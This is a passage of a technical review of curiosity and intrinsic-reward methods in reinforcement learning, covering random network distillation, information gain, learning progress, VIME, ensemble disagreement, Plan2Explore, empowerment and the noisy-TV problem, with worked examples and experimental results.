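RND had little theory behind it for its first eight years. *On the Equivalence of Random Network Distillation, Deep Ensembles, and Bayesian Inference* (2026) compares it with an ensemble, a group of networks trained on the same data from different random starting weights. The networks disagree where the data don't determine the answer, so their disagreement is commonly used to measure uncertainty. The paper proves that the expected RND error equals the ensemble's variance if the networks are infinitely wide, fully trained and have the same architecture. Real networks are finite, so this result helps explain why RND works but doesn't guarantee that it will.

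Burda and colleagues tested RND on six hard Atari games, mostly using 1.97 billion frames per run. The games sometimes repeated the agent's last action at random, so memorising a sequence of moves would not work. They compared RND with two other agents that also used the PPO learning algorithm. One had no bonus, and the other was rewarded for errors in predicting the next observation from the current one and the action.

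| Game | RND | No bonus | Next-observation error | Average human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Montezuma's Revenge | 8,152 | 2,497 | 400 | 4,753 |
| Venture | 1,859 | 0 | 1,712 | 1,188 |
| Private Eye | 8,666 | 105 | 33 | 69,571 |
| Gravitar | 3,906 | 3,426 | 3,371 | 3,351 |
| Solaris | 3,282 | 3,387 | 3,246 | 12,327 |
| Pitfall! | −3 | 0 | 0 | 6,464 |

RND was the first method to beat the average human at Montezuma's Revenge without demonstrations or access to the game's internal state. One longer run visited all 24 rooms and completed the first level once, scoring 17,500. The agent rewarded for next-observation error did much worse because it settled into moving back and forth between two rooms, and the randomly repeated actions made it impossible to predict exactly when it would cross from one to the other. RND made a large difference in only three of the six games, and in Pitfall! no agent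 found any positive reward.

When Burda and colleagues removed the task reward, RND still consistently found more than half of the rooms in Montezuma's Revenge. In the best setting, four out of five runs reached a top score of 6,700, although the agent had no information about the score.

According to the researchers, RND handles short-term choices, such as whether to touch an object, but not plans that span much of the game. The first level has four keys and six doors. Any key opens any door, but each works only once. The last room is behind two doors, so the agent must save two keys by leaving two easier doors shut. Opening the easier doors gives an immediate reward, and the bonus for exploring the last room was too small to outweigh it.

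Agents that had collected all the rewards they could reliably get often kept interacting with dangerous objects. In Montezuma's Revenge, they jumped back and forth over a moving skull and stepped on and off disappearing bridges. Burda and colleagues think this may be because agents rarely survive these situations for long, so the situations stay unfamiliar. The agents were taking risks that the task no longer rewarded, but the exploration bonus was still active, so this is not evidence of a drive that would outlast the bonus.

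### Playing games without a score

Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018), in *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, tested what agents learn from curiosity without any task reward. They trained agents in 54 environments, including 48 Atari games, and rewarded them for errors in predicting the features of the next observation. They used the game score only to evaluate the agents.

They also hid the end of each episode from the learning algorithm, because that signal can carry information about the task. In Breakout, where the player bounces a ball off a paddle to knock out bricks, an agent that receives a reward of 1 for every step it stays alive will get a high score without any curiosity. With the signal hidden, dying returned the agent to the start of the game. The agents still learned to avoid dying, because they could already predict the start well and so received little reward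 there.

At the end of training, agents using an inverse model's features scored higher than random play in 75% of the Atari games, and agents using features from a fixed random network did so in 70%. Over most of the training period, the figures were about 71% and 67%. Random play is easy to beat, but in some games the scores were comparable to those of agents trained on the score itself. Predicting raw pixels worked badly everywhere. Inverse-model features beat random ones in only 55% of the games, perhaps because Atari images are simple enough for random features to keep what matters. Only the inverse-model features helped when an agent moved from a daytime Mario level to a night-time one.

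With 2,048 copies of Super Mario Bros. running in parallel, the curious agent discovered 11 levels, found secret rooms and defeated bosses. A simulated four-legged robot learned something like walking, and another agent learned to keep two balls in the air.

Burda and colleagues suggest that curious agents earned points because game designers show players new things as they make progress, so an agent that seeks new things tends to make progress too. In Breakout, for example, each brick the agent knocks out earns points and leaves a less familiar pattern of bricks. Losing the last life brings back the original wall, which the agent can already predict.

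The exceptions fit this explanation. In a few games, including Atlantis and Ice Hockey, a curious agent did worse than random play. In Pong, the agent's rallies kept getting longer while its score levelled off, because it was rewarded for keeping the ball bouncing, and winning a point ended the rally. When curious agents controlled both paddles, the rallies became so long that the game software stopped working properly.

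### What this implies outside games

If the explanation is right, the game scores are weak evidence of how useful a curious agent would be elsewhere. A kitchen isn't designed so that unfamiliar events make it cleaner. A robot would find it harder to predict where the pieces of a dropped plate will land than what happens when it puts the plate in a cupboard, so rewarding prediction error would encourage it to drop plates. Even in a simulated maze, learning slowed drastically when Burda and colleagues added a television that the agent could switch to a random channel.

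Prediction error can still get an agent to act on its surroundings and pick up basic skills such as walking, some of which may later be useful for a task. Even then, the reward may need correcting. *Learning to See through Action* (2026), which applies prediction-error curiosity to robots, found that it biased them towards large movements. Large movements change the robot's observations more, so they tend to produce larger errors whether or not there is anything to learn.

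To correct for this, the paper trains another network to estimate how large the error usually is for a given situation and action. The reward is the logarithm of the actual error divided by the usual one. Suppose a violent swing has an error of 8, where 8 is normal, and a small push has an error of 2, where 0.5 is normal. The uncorrected reward would favour the swing, but the corrected reward is log 1 = 0 for the swing and log 4, or about 1.4, for the push.

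## Rewarding what the agent learns: information gain and learning progress

An agent rewarded for prediction error gets reward from randomness as well as from things it has yet to learn. Rewarding the learning itself avoids this problem but requires a way to measure how much the agent has learned.

### Two coins

The standard measure comes from the statistician Dennis Lindley, who proposed in 1956 that scientists should choose experiments by how much they can expect to learn from them. It rests on entropy, which Aubret and colleagues define as the average information needed to determine an unknown quantity. If an agent gives each possible answer θ a probability p(θ), the entropy in bits is

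$$H(\Theta) = -\sum_{\theta} p(\theta) \log_2 p(\theta)$$

Two equally likely answers have an entropy of 1 bit. If the agent is 90% sure of one of them, the entropy is 0.469 bits, and if it is certain, the entropy is 0. Expected information gain is the entropy before an observation y minus the average entropy after it:

$$\text{expected information gain} = H(\Theta) - \mathbb{E}_y\big[H(\Theta \mid y)\big]$$

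Suppose an agent has two coins. It knows that the first is fair. The second is equally likely to be a coin that lands heads 10% of the time or one that lands heads 90% of the time, and the agent doesn't know which. For either coin, the next flip has a 50% chance of heads, so the result carries 1 bit of surprise. The agent learns 0 bits about the fair coin's bias from flipping it, because it already knows the bias. If the second coin lands heads, the agent becomes 90% sure that it favours heads, and if it lands tails, 90% sure that it favours tails. Either way, the entropy of the agent's belief about the second coin's bias falls from 1 bit to 0.469 bits, an information gain of 0.531 bits.

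Once the agent has learned the second coin's bias, further flips give no information gain, but a reward for squared prediction error would still average 0.09 per flip.

*Optimal experimental design* (2024) notes that expected information gain equals the mutual information between the unknown quantity and the observation. Mutual information is symmetric, so we can also calculate the gain by taking the uncertainty about the next flip and subtracting the uncertainty that would remain if the agent knew the coin's bias. The results are the same as before, 1 − 1 = 0 for the fair coin and 1 − 0.469 = 0.531 for the other. Some of the practical methods below start from this version because a program can often estimate uncertainty about observations more easily than uncertainty about the world.

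A third version measures how far the observation moved the agent's beliefs. The Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence from the prior, the beliefs before the observation, to the posterior, the beliefs after it, is

$$D_{\text{KL}} = \sum_{\theta} p(\theta \mid y) \log_2 \frac{p(\theta \mid y)}{p(\theta)}$$

The average KL divergence over the possible observations also equals the expected information gain, but on a single flip the divergence can differ from the reduction in entropy. If the second coin lands heads and then tails, the agent is back to 50–50. The tail raises its entropy by 0.531 bits, as if it had lost information, while the KL divergence for that flip is 0.737 bits. A second head would have lowered the entropy by 0.374 bits, with a divergence of only 0.096 bits. After the first head, the chance of a tail is 18% and the chance of another head is 82%, so both measures average 0.211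 bits. *Information Theory and Statistics* (2015) describes the divergence as a better measure of information gained because it is never negative. When the divergence is used as a reward for each step, it is largest when evidence overturns something the agent believed.

None of these versions takes into account what the information is for, whereas the value of information does. According to *Optimal experimental design*, Lindley did not derive his criterion from decision theory, but José Bernardo later gave it a decision-theoretic justification.

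### Rewarding improvement

To calculate information gain exactly, an agent needs a probability for every way the world might work. Schmidhuber's 1991 system avoided this by rewarding the improvement in its predictions. For the lamp switch described earlier, the first two improvements are about 0.19 and 0.047. For a fair coin, the average improvement soon reaches zero.

In his system, a second network learned to estimate the predictor's usual error in each situation, and the reward was the change in this estimate. He tested it in a world of 100 states that responded to the agent partly at random and partly by fixed rules. The error on the fixed rules fell up to ten times faster than with random exploration, because the agent spent its time in states where its predictions could still improve.

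*Reinforcement Driven Information Acquisition in Non-Deterministic Environments* (Storck, Hochreiter and Schmidhuber, 1995) introduced information theory to this line of research. Its agent counted how often each action led to each next state and estimated probabilities from the counts. The reward was how much the latest observation changed those estimates, measured by the sum of the differences, the change in entropy or the KL divergence.

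The larger of their two test worlds had 100 states in a chain. In each of the first 99, one action moved the agent forward and the other 99 did nothing. In the last state, every action sent the agent to a random state. Random exploration needed 1.6 billion actions to estimate the world's total entropy as 459 (the true value was 460.5), while the rewarded agent needed 26 million. The gap was much smaller for a rough estimate of 170, which took random exploration 3 million actions and the rewarded agent 1.1 million. In a ten-state version, the rewarded agent was well behind random exploration after 1,024 actions because it first had to find out where it could learn anything.

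The most random place in this world also had the most to learn. An agent needs many observations to estimate the odds of a hundred outcomes, so a reward for learning should send it there for a while. Storck and colleagues show that the reward for a random outcome shrinks roughly as 1/n after n tries, faster than the 1/√n of a count-based bonus. The reward is zero for an action that always has the same result.

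### Compression progress

Schmidhuber later generalised learning progress to compression progress. Let C(p, h) be the number of bits needed to store the agent's history h using a model p, including the bits needed to store the model itself. When the agent replaces an old model with a new one, the reward is

$$r = C(p_{\text{old}}, h) - C(p_{\text{new}}, h)$$

If an agent has recorded 1,000 observations of a lamp and sees no pattern in them, it needs about 1,000 bits to store them. If it then notices that the lamp alternates between on and off, it can replace the whole record with a rule of perhaps 20 bits, and its reward is the 980 bits saved. A fair coin offers no lasting reward, because 1,000 flips take 1,000 bits to store however long the agent studies them. A dark room doesn't either, because 1,000 observations of it take almost no bits from the start.

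Both models have to be tested on the same history. If the agent compared its error on yesterday's difficult data with its error on today's easy data, it would record progress without having learned anything. But the history keeps growing, so retesting on all of it takes longer and longer. Schmidhuber says practical systems have therefore used only part of it, and his own early ones looked only at the effect of the latest learning step. Oudeyer and colleagues objected that chance could distort a comparison before and after a single experience. Schmidhuber replied that chance changes cancel out over time.

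Compression progress also differs from information gain because an agent can make it without new observations, by finding a better explanation of old data. An ideal reasoner would have drawn every conclusion as soon as the data arrived, but real learners don't. Schmidhuber gives the example of the digits of π, which look like noise to a learner that only estimates frequencies, even though a short program generates them all. The available reward therefore depends on what kinds of pattern the learner can find.

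### Robots that follow their own progress

In *Intrinsic Motivation Systems for Autonomous Mental Development*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and Hafner (2007) applied learning progress to robots with a system called Intelligent Adaptive Curiosity. The robot divides the situations it meets into regions, tracks how quickly its prediction error is falling in each, and favours actions in the region where it is falling fastest. Suppose its error is steady at 0.01 when it looks at a wall and at 0.9 when it listens to another robot, but has fallen from 0.6 to 0.4 while pushing a ball. It will keep pushing the ball until that error levels off. A reward for prediction error would have kept it listening to the other robot.

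In *The Playground Experiment*, Oudeyer, Kaplan and colleagues ran the system on a real robot. Its activities grew more complex over time, although nobody had programmed a sequence. In a related experiment, the researchers placed a robot among objects, only some of which could communicate. The robot first explored activities that involved no communication and later turned to vocal exchanges, without having a specific drive to communicate. The order came from what was easiest to learn at each point. The programmers didn't specify it, but they influenced it through the sensors, movements and prediction method they gave the robot.

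Schmidhuber's main objection to the robots' method is that it looks only one step ahead, so a small improvement now outweighs a much larger one that takes several steps to reach. Progress is also harder to measure with camera images than with a few sensor readings, which discouraged researchers from using it in deep reinforcement learning. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* has since revived the idea in a method called Learning Progress Monitoring.

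Oudeyer and others think that people may work in a similar way. *Intrinsic motivation, curiosity, and learning* (Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes, 2016) discusses the learning progress hypothesis, which holds that curiosity leads to learning, and that learning is itself rewarding and so strengthens curiosity. The paper cites experiments in which infants preferred to look at things of intermediate complexity. These results fit the hypothesis, but they fit equally well with an older theory that people simply like a moderate amount of surprise.

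### VIME

Neural networks have thousands or millions of weights, the numbers that training adjusts, and no program can calculate exact probabilities for all their possible values. VIME, short for Variational Information Maximizing Exploration, uses an approximation. Houthooft, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *VIME*, trained a network to predict the next state, but gave each weight a mean and a standard deviation instead of a single value. A large standard deviation means that the data have not yet settled what the weight should be. The reward is

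$$r = r_{\text{task}} + \beta \, D_{\text{KL}}\big[\,q_{\text{new}}(\theta) \,\|\, q_{\text{old}}(\theta)\,\big]$$

where q is the distribution over the weights θ before and after the network learns from the latest step. If an observation moves a weight's mean but leaves its standard deviation σ unchanged, that weight contributes (shift/σ)²/2. With σ = 1, a shift of 0.1 contributes 0.005. With σ = 0.1, it contributes 0.5, a hundred times as much, because the network had been much surer of the old value.

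The network stores two numbers for every weight, and at each step the program must calculate how far the weights would move if the network learned from that step. Houthooft and colleagues estimate this with a single calculation instead of full retraining. Their prediction networks were small, with one hidden layer of 32 units or two of 64, and the states were lists of at most 33 numbers, not images.

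Houthooft and colleagues also divide each reward by the median of recent ones. A typical step therefore earns about β however little the agent is learning, and the reward mainly reflects how much the agent learns from one step relative to others. They argue that this does no harm, because the differences between steps vanish once the model has learned everything.

The VIME experiments used three simulated control tasks with almost no reward: driving an underpowered car out of a valley, swinging up a pole, and making a two-legged "cheetah" move forward. VIME reached the goal in most cases. An agent that explored by adding random noise to its movements almost never succeeded, and an agent rewarded for the prediction error of the same kind of network also did badly. Adding random numbers to the reward did not help, so VIME's advantage did not come from disturbing the learning process. When β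 was too high, the agent explored at the expense of the task.

VIME's advantage over simpler methods is less clear. *Comprehensive Overview of Reward Engineering and Shaping in Advancing Reinforcement Learning Applications* (2024) reviews a comparison of VIME with hashed visit counts. VIME did better on the cheetah task, about as well on the car task, and worse on a harder task in which a swimming robot collects objects.

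Houthooft and colleagues also connect their reward to compression progress. If the approximate distribution q matches the exact posterior, compression progress equals the KL divergence used in their reward, but with the old and new beliefs swapped. The two versions performed about equally well in their experiments.

### Disagreement between models

Pathak, Gandhi and Gupta (2019), in *Self-Supervised Exploration via Disagreement*, use the disagreement within an ensemble instead of one network with uncertain weights. Five models learn to predict the next state, each from a different random sample of the data. The reward is the variance of the predictions:

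$$r = \frac{1}{K} \sum_{k=1}^{K} \lVert f_k(s,a) - \bar{f}(s,a) \rVert^2$$

where K is the number of models, $f_k$ is the prediction of model k and $\bar{f}$ is their average. If five models predict 0.2, 0.4, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8, the reward is 0.04. After enough flips of a fair coin, all five predict 0.5 and the reward is zero.

Pathak and colleagues checked this with images of handwritten digits. A 0 always led to another 0, but a 1 led to a random digit from 2 to 9. The prediction error stayed higher after a 1, while disagreement fell almost to zero in both cases.

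The extra models greatly increase the number of weights to train. In a comparison in *Variational Dynamic for Self-Supervised Exploration in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the ensemble had 26.5 million weights and a single prediction model had 2.65 million. However, the agent can calculate the reward before it acts, because the formula does not include what happens next. Pathak and colleagues used this to adjust the policy directly to increase the models' disagreement, as in supervised training, instead of waiting to see which actions produced more reward.

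They tested this on a real robot arm with three objects on a table. After about 700 interactions, 67% of the arm's attempts touched objects it had not seen in training, compared with 17% for random movements and 1% for an agent rewarded for prediction error. The last comparison overstates the advantage of disagreement as a reward, because the prediction-error agent used a slower learning method. In a simulated version of the task, learning was about ten times faster with direct adjustment than with that method.

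Disagreement between the models is also only a rough measure of information gain. If all the models make the same mistake, they don't disagree, so the agent gets no reward. Models that predict only averages miss some of what there is to learn, too. If they already agree that a machine's output averages 5, the agent gets no reward for finding out whether the output ranges from 4 to 6 or from 0 to 10.

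### Planning to learn with Plan2Explore

Most exploration bonuses reward an agent for reaching somewhere new after it has arrived, by which time the place is less new. Plan2Explore looks for places where it expects to learn. Sekar, Rybkin and colleagues (2020), in *Planning to Explore via Self-Supervised World Models*, gave it a world model that can simulate many steps ahead in a compressed form, without generating images. It repeats four steps:

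1. Train the world model on all the data so far.
2. Train five small networks to predict the features of the next image, and use their variance as the reward.
3. Train an exploration policy inside the world model to maximise that reward over many future steps.
4. Run the policy in the real environment to collect more data.

The reward has the same form as before, with K − 1 in place of K. Sekar and colleagues derive it from information gain, written as total uncertainty minus the uncertainty due to randomness. If the randomness is assumed to be the same everywhere, only the total matters, and it is greatest where the models' predictions differ most. The researchers say the five networks add little computation because they are small and train in parallel.

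After exploring for 3.5 million steps without any task reward, the system received a reward function for each of 20 simulated control tasks. For each task, it trained a new policy inside the world model, with no further practice in the environment. The table shows the average score and the scores on three individual tasks. All the agents learned from images. Dreamer, listed last, used the same kind of world model but received the task reward throughout.

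| Task | Plan2Explore | Prediction error | Random actions | Dreamer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average of 20 tasks | 564 | 489 | 342 | 695 |
| Hopper Hop | 433 | 390 | 12 | 337 |
| Finger Turn Hard | 271 | 290 | 464 | 436 |
| Quadruped Walk | 183 | 368 | 130 | 921 |

Sekar and colleagues say that Plan2Explore almost matches Dreamer. It averaged 81% of Dreamer's score, with large differences between tasks. It did best where random movement achieves little, as in hopping, but collected poor data for teaching a four-legged robot to walk. Planning ahead helped a great deal. In a separate test on eight tasks, with 150,000 steps of practice on each after exploration, Plan2Explore averaged 644, while a version that looked only one step beyond its past experience averaged 259.

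The main advantage of exploring without a task is that the same data can serve many tasks. Plan2Explore learned a world model that worked for making a simulated cheetah run forward, run backward and flip over, whereas Dreamer's model, trained only on running forward, was of little use for the other two tasks.

Plan2Explore also separates exploration from the task more cleanly than adding a bonus to the task reward does. The task policy is a new network that never trains on the exploration reward. It uses the world model and the data from exploration, so any behavior the exploration policy learned can affect it only indirectly. *Learning to See through Action* groups Plan2Explore, VIME and disagreement as ways to use a learned world model for exploration.

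### The information term in active inference

Active inference, a theory of perception and action developed by the neuroscientist Karl Friston, makes information-seeking part of how an agent chooses every action. In its early form, the theory seemed to imply the opposite of curiosity. Schmidhuber, discussing a version from 2010, points out that its agents act to make their sensations predictable, so they should prefer to sit in a dark room. Friston and colleagues had anticipated the objection themselves. In later versions, the agent scores each plan by a quantity called expected free energy, which has an explicit term for information. With the sign reversed so that higher is better, the score is

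$$\text{score} = \text{expected information gain} + \mathbb{E}\big[\log_2 p(o)\big]$$

The distribution p(o) represents the agent's preferences, with a high probability for outcomes o that it should bring about.

The first term is the same kind of quantity that VIME approximates, and adding it to a measure of success is much like adding an exploration bonus. But there is no separate weight β, because both terms are in bits. If the agent's preferences make an on-time delivery twice as probable as a late one, being on time is worth 1 bit more than being late, as much as learning how a hidden coin has landed. If they make it ten times as probable, the difference is 3.3 bits. Designers can still change the balance by making the preferences stronger or weaker, so the lack of a separate weight is partly a difference in notation.

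More importantly, the information term in active inference, unlike an exploration bonus, is part of the agent's decision rule and stays there after training. It falls to zero only when the agent has nothing left to learn that is relevant to its model.

Agents can also be rewarded for information about the current state of the world. VIME rewards learning how the world works, so it would give no reward for uncovering a fair coin that has already landed. Active inference usually rewards both kinds of information, and would value seeing the coin at 1 bit even if the result made no difference to any decision. Some animals seem to value such information too. Oudeyer, Gottlieb and Lopes describe experiments in which monkeys about to receive either a large or a small reward preferred a cue that revealed which one was coming, although it could not change the outcome. In a later study, monkeys gave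 up some juice to see the cue.

### Empowerment

Empowerment, which is sometimes grouped with these rewards, measures an agent's control rather than its knowledge. Alexander Klyubin and colleagues defined it in 2005 as the greatest amount of information an agent could send into its own future observations through its actions. When the results of actions are certain, this is the logarithm of the number of different outcomes the agent can bring about. A robot in the middle of a room that can step in four directions has an empowerment of log₂ 4 = 2 bits over one step. In a corner, two of the four moves leave it where it is, so there are three outcomes and 1.58 bits. In a locked cell too small to move in, it has 0 bits. Schmidhuber notes that the calculation assumes the agent already has a good model of the world, so the agent may have nothing left to learn. The robot would receive the same 2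 bits on its thousandth visit to the middle of the room, and would still have a reason to stay out of the cell.

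## Checking what the reward selects: the noisy-TV problem and related traps

Training leads an agent to wherever its intrinsic reward is highest, which may be a place with nothing to learn. The best-known case is the noisy-TV problem, in which a curious agent seeks out a source of randomness it can never learn to predict.

Suppose an agent's reward is its prediction error, and it can either walk down a new corridor or look at a screen of random static. As it learns the corridor, its errors there fall from 1 to 0.5, 0.25 and so on, so their total never exceeds 2 however many times it goes back. Its error on the screen stays at about 1. After 100 looks at the screen, the agent has earned as much as it would from learning 50 corridors perfectly, and it can keep earning at the same rate. Discounting hardly helps, since with γ = 0.99 the discounted total is about 100 for the screen and 1.98 for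 the corridor.

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* defines the problem by splitting the agent's next observation into two parts:

$$o' = g(s', a) + \epsilon$$

The first part, g, depends on the action a and the new state s′, while ε is noise unrelated to how the environment works. More data will reduce the agent's uncertainty about g (epistemic uncertainty) but won't help it predict ε (aleatoric uncertainty). The larger the noise, the more a reward for novelty or prediction error depends on ε. The noise may be there all the time, like a television left on, or the agent may trigger it by pressing a button.

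A model's own limits can also keep its errors high, even when the world is not random. For example, a model with no memory will never learn when to expect a bell that rings every 500 steps.

### A television with a remote control

Burda and colleagues tested the noisy-TV thought experiment in a simulated maze of nine rooms. The agent started in the room furthest from the goal and could move forward, turn 15 degrees left or right, or do nothing. It received a task reward of 1 for reaching the goal and 0 otherwise. The agent never found the goal in any trial without a curiosity reward, but with one it usually learned to reach the goal every time. The researchers then added a television to the maze and an action that let the agent switch it to a random channel. This slowed learning drastically, whether the agent predicted inverse-model features or features from a random network, though some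 agents did eventually learn to reach the goal consistently.

Inverse-model features should exclude a television that changes by itself, because the picture carries no information about the agent's actions. But if the agent has a remote control, a change of picture becomes the best evidence that it pressed the button, so training pushes the encoder to represent the picture. The forward model then has to predict the next picture, which is random.

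Visit counts and random network distillation (RND) cope better with a noisy TV that repeats a few images than with one that keeps showing new ones. With ten channels, the agent has seen each about 100 times after 1,000 looks, and a count-based bonus with β = 1 has fallen to about 0.1. If the screen shows a new picture every time, the bonus never falls. Mavor-Parker, Young and colleagues (2021), in *Escaping Stochastic Traps with Aleatoric Mapping Agents*, tested such a screen in Super Mario Bros. and Space Invaders. They added an action that replaced the next frame with a picture from CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs. Both RND and inverse-model features were vulnerable to it. The researchers conclude that RND can escape a trap only if the trap doesn't contain too many new images.

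They also found a trap that was already part of the Atari game Bank Heist. The player drives a getaway car through mazes, robbing banks and dropping dynamite on police cars. The banks move to random places whenever the car leaves a maze and comes back. An agent with only an inverse-model curiosity reward learned to drive in and out endlessly while dropping dynamite, because it couldn't predict where the banks would reappear or when the dynamite would explode. Its game score rose because a bank sometimes reappeared on top of the car, but the area of the maze it covered fell sharply, so the score was a misleading measure of exploration.

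### Taking the noise out of the reward

One remedy is to estimate how much of the error is noise and subtract it. Mavor-Parker and colleagues gave the prediction network two outputs, a prediction and an estimate of its variance $\hat{\sigma}^2$. The reward, averaged over all the numbers in the observation, is

$$r = (s' - \hat{s}')^2 - \eta \, \hat{\sigma}^2$$

For a fair coin, the squared error and the variance are both 0.25, so with η = 1 the reward is zero. The Mario and Space Invaders experiments used η = 2, so correctly estimated noise reduces the agent's reward.

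In a grid of four or six rooms, one useless action filled about half of the agent's next observation with random values. An agent with a plain prediction-error reward then visited far fewer states, while an agent with the corrected reward was almost unaffected. The corrected agent also did best in the two video games when the CIFAR-10 screen was present, although RND and inverse-model features did better when the screen was absent. When Mavor-Parker and colleagues applied the correction to inverse-model features in Bank Heist, the car explored more of the maze but scored fewer points.

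The weakness is in how the network learns the variance. With the standard settings, its training loss is lowest when the estimated variance equals the average squared error, whatever the cause of that error. If the variance estimate rises to match the error before the prediction improves, the agent stops earning a reward for things it could still learn. Mavor-Parker and colleagues acknowledge that nothing guarantees the method cleanly separates noise from learnable error. They also warn that the variance estimates may be unreliable in unfamiliar places, where they matter most for exploration.

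Curiosity in Hindsight, a method that Daniel Jarrett and colleagues published in 2022, removes the noise from the prediction instead. After each step, a network summarizes the part of the outcome that was due to chance, and the prediction model receives this summary as an extra input. For a coin toss, the summary is "heads" or "tails", so the model predicts the result perfectly and the agent earns no reward. If the summary contained the whole outcome, every error would be zero, so training also requires the summary to be independent of the state and action. If the summary still includes predictable details, the agent loses its reward for learning them, and if it omits some of the noise, the agent still earns a reward for that noise.

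A third approach rewards changes in belief. Tinker, Doya and Tani (2024), in *Intrinsic Rewards for Exploration without Harm from Observational Noise*, trained agents to navigate simulated mazes. The reward was the KL divergence between an agent's beliefs about hidden variables before and after each observation. Noise in the observations hindered these agents much less than it hindered agents rewarded for prediction error. Whether this approach works depends on what the hidden variables represent. If they included the picture on a television, each new picture would change the agent's beliefs and earn it another reward.

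### Learning Progress Monitoring

*Beyond Noisy-TVs* returns to Schmidhuber's idea of rewarding improvement. Its method, Learning Progress Monitoring, uses one network to predict the next observation and another to predict how wrong the first network used to be. It works as follows:

1. At each step, record the logarithm of the prediction's mean squared error in a short queue, which held 100 or 128 entries in the main experiments.
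2. At regular intervals, retrain the prediction network on the stored observations and the error network on the queue. The queue's entries come from before the update, so the error network learns the old errors.
3. Reward the agent with the expected old log error minus the actual new one.

If the error in a corridor falls from 1 to 0.5, the reward is log 2, or about 0.69. The error on a screen of static is about the same before and after, so the reward averages zero, although individual looks earn a little more or less. Because the reward uses logarithms, a fall from 0.002 to 0.001 also earns 0.69, so the agent has as much reason to perfect a prediction that is already good as to improve a bad one.

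The paper proves that an idealised version of this reward is at least a constant multiple of the information gain, and is zero exactly when the information gain is zero. The proof assumes, among other things, that the noise is independent and has a bell-shaped distribution. The paper calls the reward a "monotone indicator" of information gain, but the theorem is weaker than that, because a lower bound still allows a smaller gain to receive a larger reward.

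In the handwritten-digit test that Pathak and colleagues had used for disagreement, the reward for both predictable and random digits fell to zero after about 150 training steps. A method that subtracts the estimated noise took about 400 steps to do the same. The next test used a three-room maze with 2,176 places to visit and no task reward. With a wall of flickering pixels in the maze, the new method visited 1,434 places on average, the most of any method. It also visited the most, 1,340, when the agent's view changed to a random photograph whenever the agent did nothing. Without noise, a method that rewards distance from earlier states in the episode did slightly better than the new method.

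The clearest comparison uses a modified version of a task in which the agent drives an underpowered car out of a valley. The modified task has an extra action that freezes the car and returns random numbers in place of its position and speed. The table shows how much of the space of positions and speeds each agent covered over five runs.

| Reward | Coverage without noise | Coverage with noise | Relative drop |
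|---|---|---|---|
| Learning Progress Monitoring | 76.5% | 67.0% | 12% |
| Disagreement between models | 91.2% | 61.0% | 33% |
| RND | 45.5% | 28.0% | 38% |
| Error minus estimated noise | 33.0% | 13.2% | 60% |
| Error on inverse-model features | 90.9% | 12.8% | 86% |

Learning Progress Monitoring lost the least coverage, but its lead over disagreement is small given that its results had a standard deviation of nearly 15 points. Without noise, it covered much less than disagreement or inverse-model features did. The method that subtracts noise lost more than half its coverage here, although noise had barely affected it in its developers' grid world.

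Learning Progress Monitoring achieved the best results in four of six Atari games. Adding a noisy action lowered its score by 3.9% in Space Invaders and 4.7% in Up'n Down. In Montezuma's Revenge, it began to score within 20 million steps, compared with 50 million for RND.

### An alarm that may never ring

Randomness can draw an agent away from useful evidence even when the agent knows exactly how the randomness works. Viteri and colleagues show this with an imaginary machine whose alarm will either ring once, after an unknown delay, or never ring. At startup, the agent makes an irreversible choice to inspect the machine or play with it. If it inspects, a display shows whether the alarm will ever ring and then goes dark. If it plays, it never sees that answer, but the display stays on, showing a digit that the agent controls with buttons and a colour set by a fair coin toss. The agent can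 listen for the alarm in both cases. It knows the rule behind the display from the start, so it has nothing to learn from playing with the display.

Viteri and colleagues calculate which policies earn the most of each reward, without training any agents, so any failure comes from the reward and not from poor training. The results therefore do not predict what a partly trained agent would do.

To judge which of two policies explores better, they compare the evidence that each collects. Imagine a forger who has the record of everything that policy A did and observed, and who wants to fake the record that policy B would have produced. The forger may use random numbers and may wait for A to collect more, but isn't told which of the possible worlds is the real one. The forger's error is

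$$\delta = \min_{\text{methods}} \; \max_{\text{worlds}} \; d(\text{forged record}, \text{real record})$$

where d is the largest difference between the probabilities that the two kinds of record give to any event. If this error can get as close to zero as we like for every length of record, A's evidence is at least as good as B's. If the reverse is not true, A is strictly better.

Inspecting does better than playing on this test. A forger with the inspector's record can copy the alarm readings and generate the display from its known rule. A forger with the player's record has to guess what an inspection would have shown. As long as the alarm has been silent, the player's record fits both a world where the alarm rings later and a world where it never rings, so whatever the forger writes, the error is at least 1/2 in one of those worlds. For a policy that inspects with probability s, the error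 is (1 − s)/2.

| Reward | What the best policies do at startup | When this holds |
|---|---|---|
| Visit counts | Play | Total over any fixed period of at least 64 steps |
| Surprise | Play | Any discount factor below 1 |
| Empowerment | Play | Any discount factor below 1, or the long-run average |
| Information gain | Inspect | Any discount factor below 1, or any fixed period |
| Information gain | Either, since all policies tie | Undiscounted total over unlimited time |

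The count-based bonus depends on how often the agent has seen each reading. An inspector's dark display always reads zero, so the bonus for another zero keeps shrinking. Over 1,000 steps, an inspector can earn at most about 65, while a player can earn at least 85. Surprise is the negative logarithm of the probability the agent gave its observation, so the player earns 1 bit for every coin toss even though it already knew the odds. Raising the discount factor, however close to 1, doesn't change the agent's choice. With empowerment, the player earns 1 bit at each display reading because its buttons still control the digit, while the inspector's buttons no longer do anything.

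Inspecting gives 1 bit of information immediately if the agent initially thinks the alarm is equally likely to ring or not. Over unlimited time, however, every policy gains the same total of 2 bits, because a player also learns from silence. Viteri and colleagues give the possible delays probabilities of 1/4, 1/8, 1/16 and so on, so after ten silent readings the player thinks there is only a 1 in 1,025 chance that the alarm will ever ring. The player's average uncertainty shrinks towards zero as the readings continue. But however long the silence lasts, there is a possible world where the alarm rings at the next reading, and in that world the silence has misled the player.

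The case against playing therefore depends partly on requiring the forger to be accurate in every world. If the forger only had to be accurate on average across worlds, the player's evidence would eventually be as good as the inspector's, but it would take longer to arrive. The difference between these standards disappears when there are finitely many worlds and the agent gives each a nonzero probability. For example, if four worlds are equally likely and the average error is 1%, the error in any one of them can't exceed 4%. Viteri and colleagues prove that in this finite case, total information gain rises with every strict improvement in exploration, even if no policy can identify the real world.

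Rewarding agents for spreading their visits evenly over states also fails, even with finitely many worlds. In one example, the agent chooses between a test, which sends it to one of two rooms depending on a hidden fact, and a coin toss, which sends it to either room at random. The coin toss spreads visits more evenly, so every optimal policy chooses it and never learns the fact.

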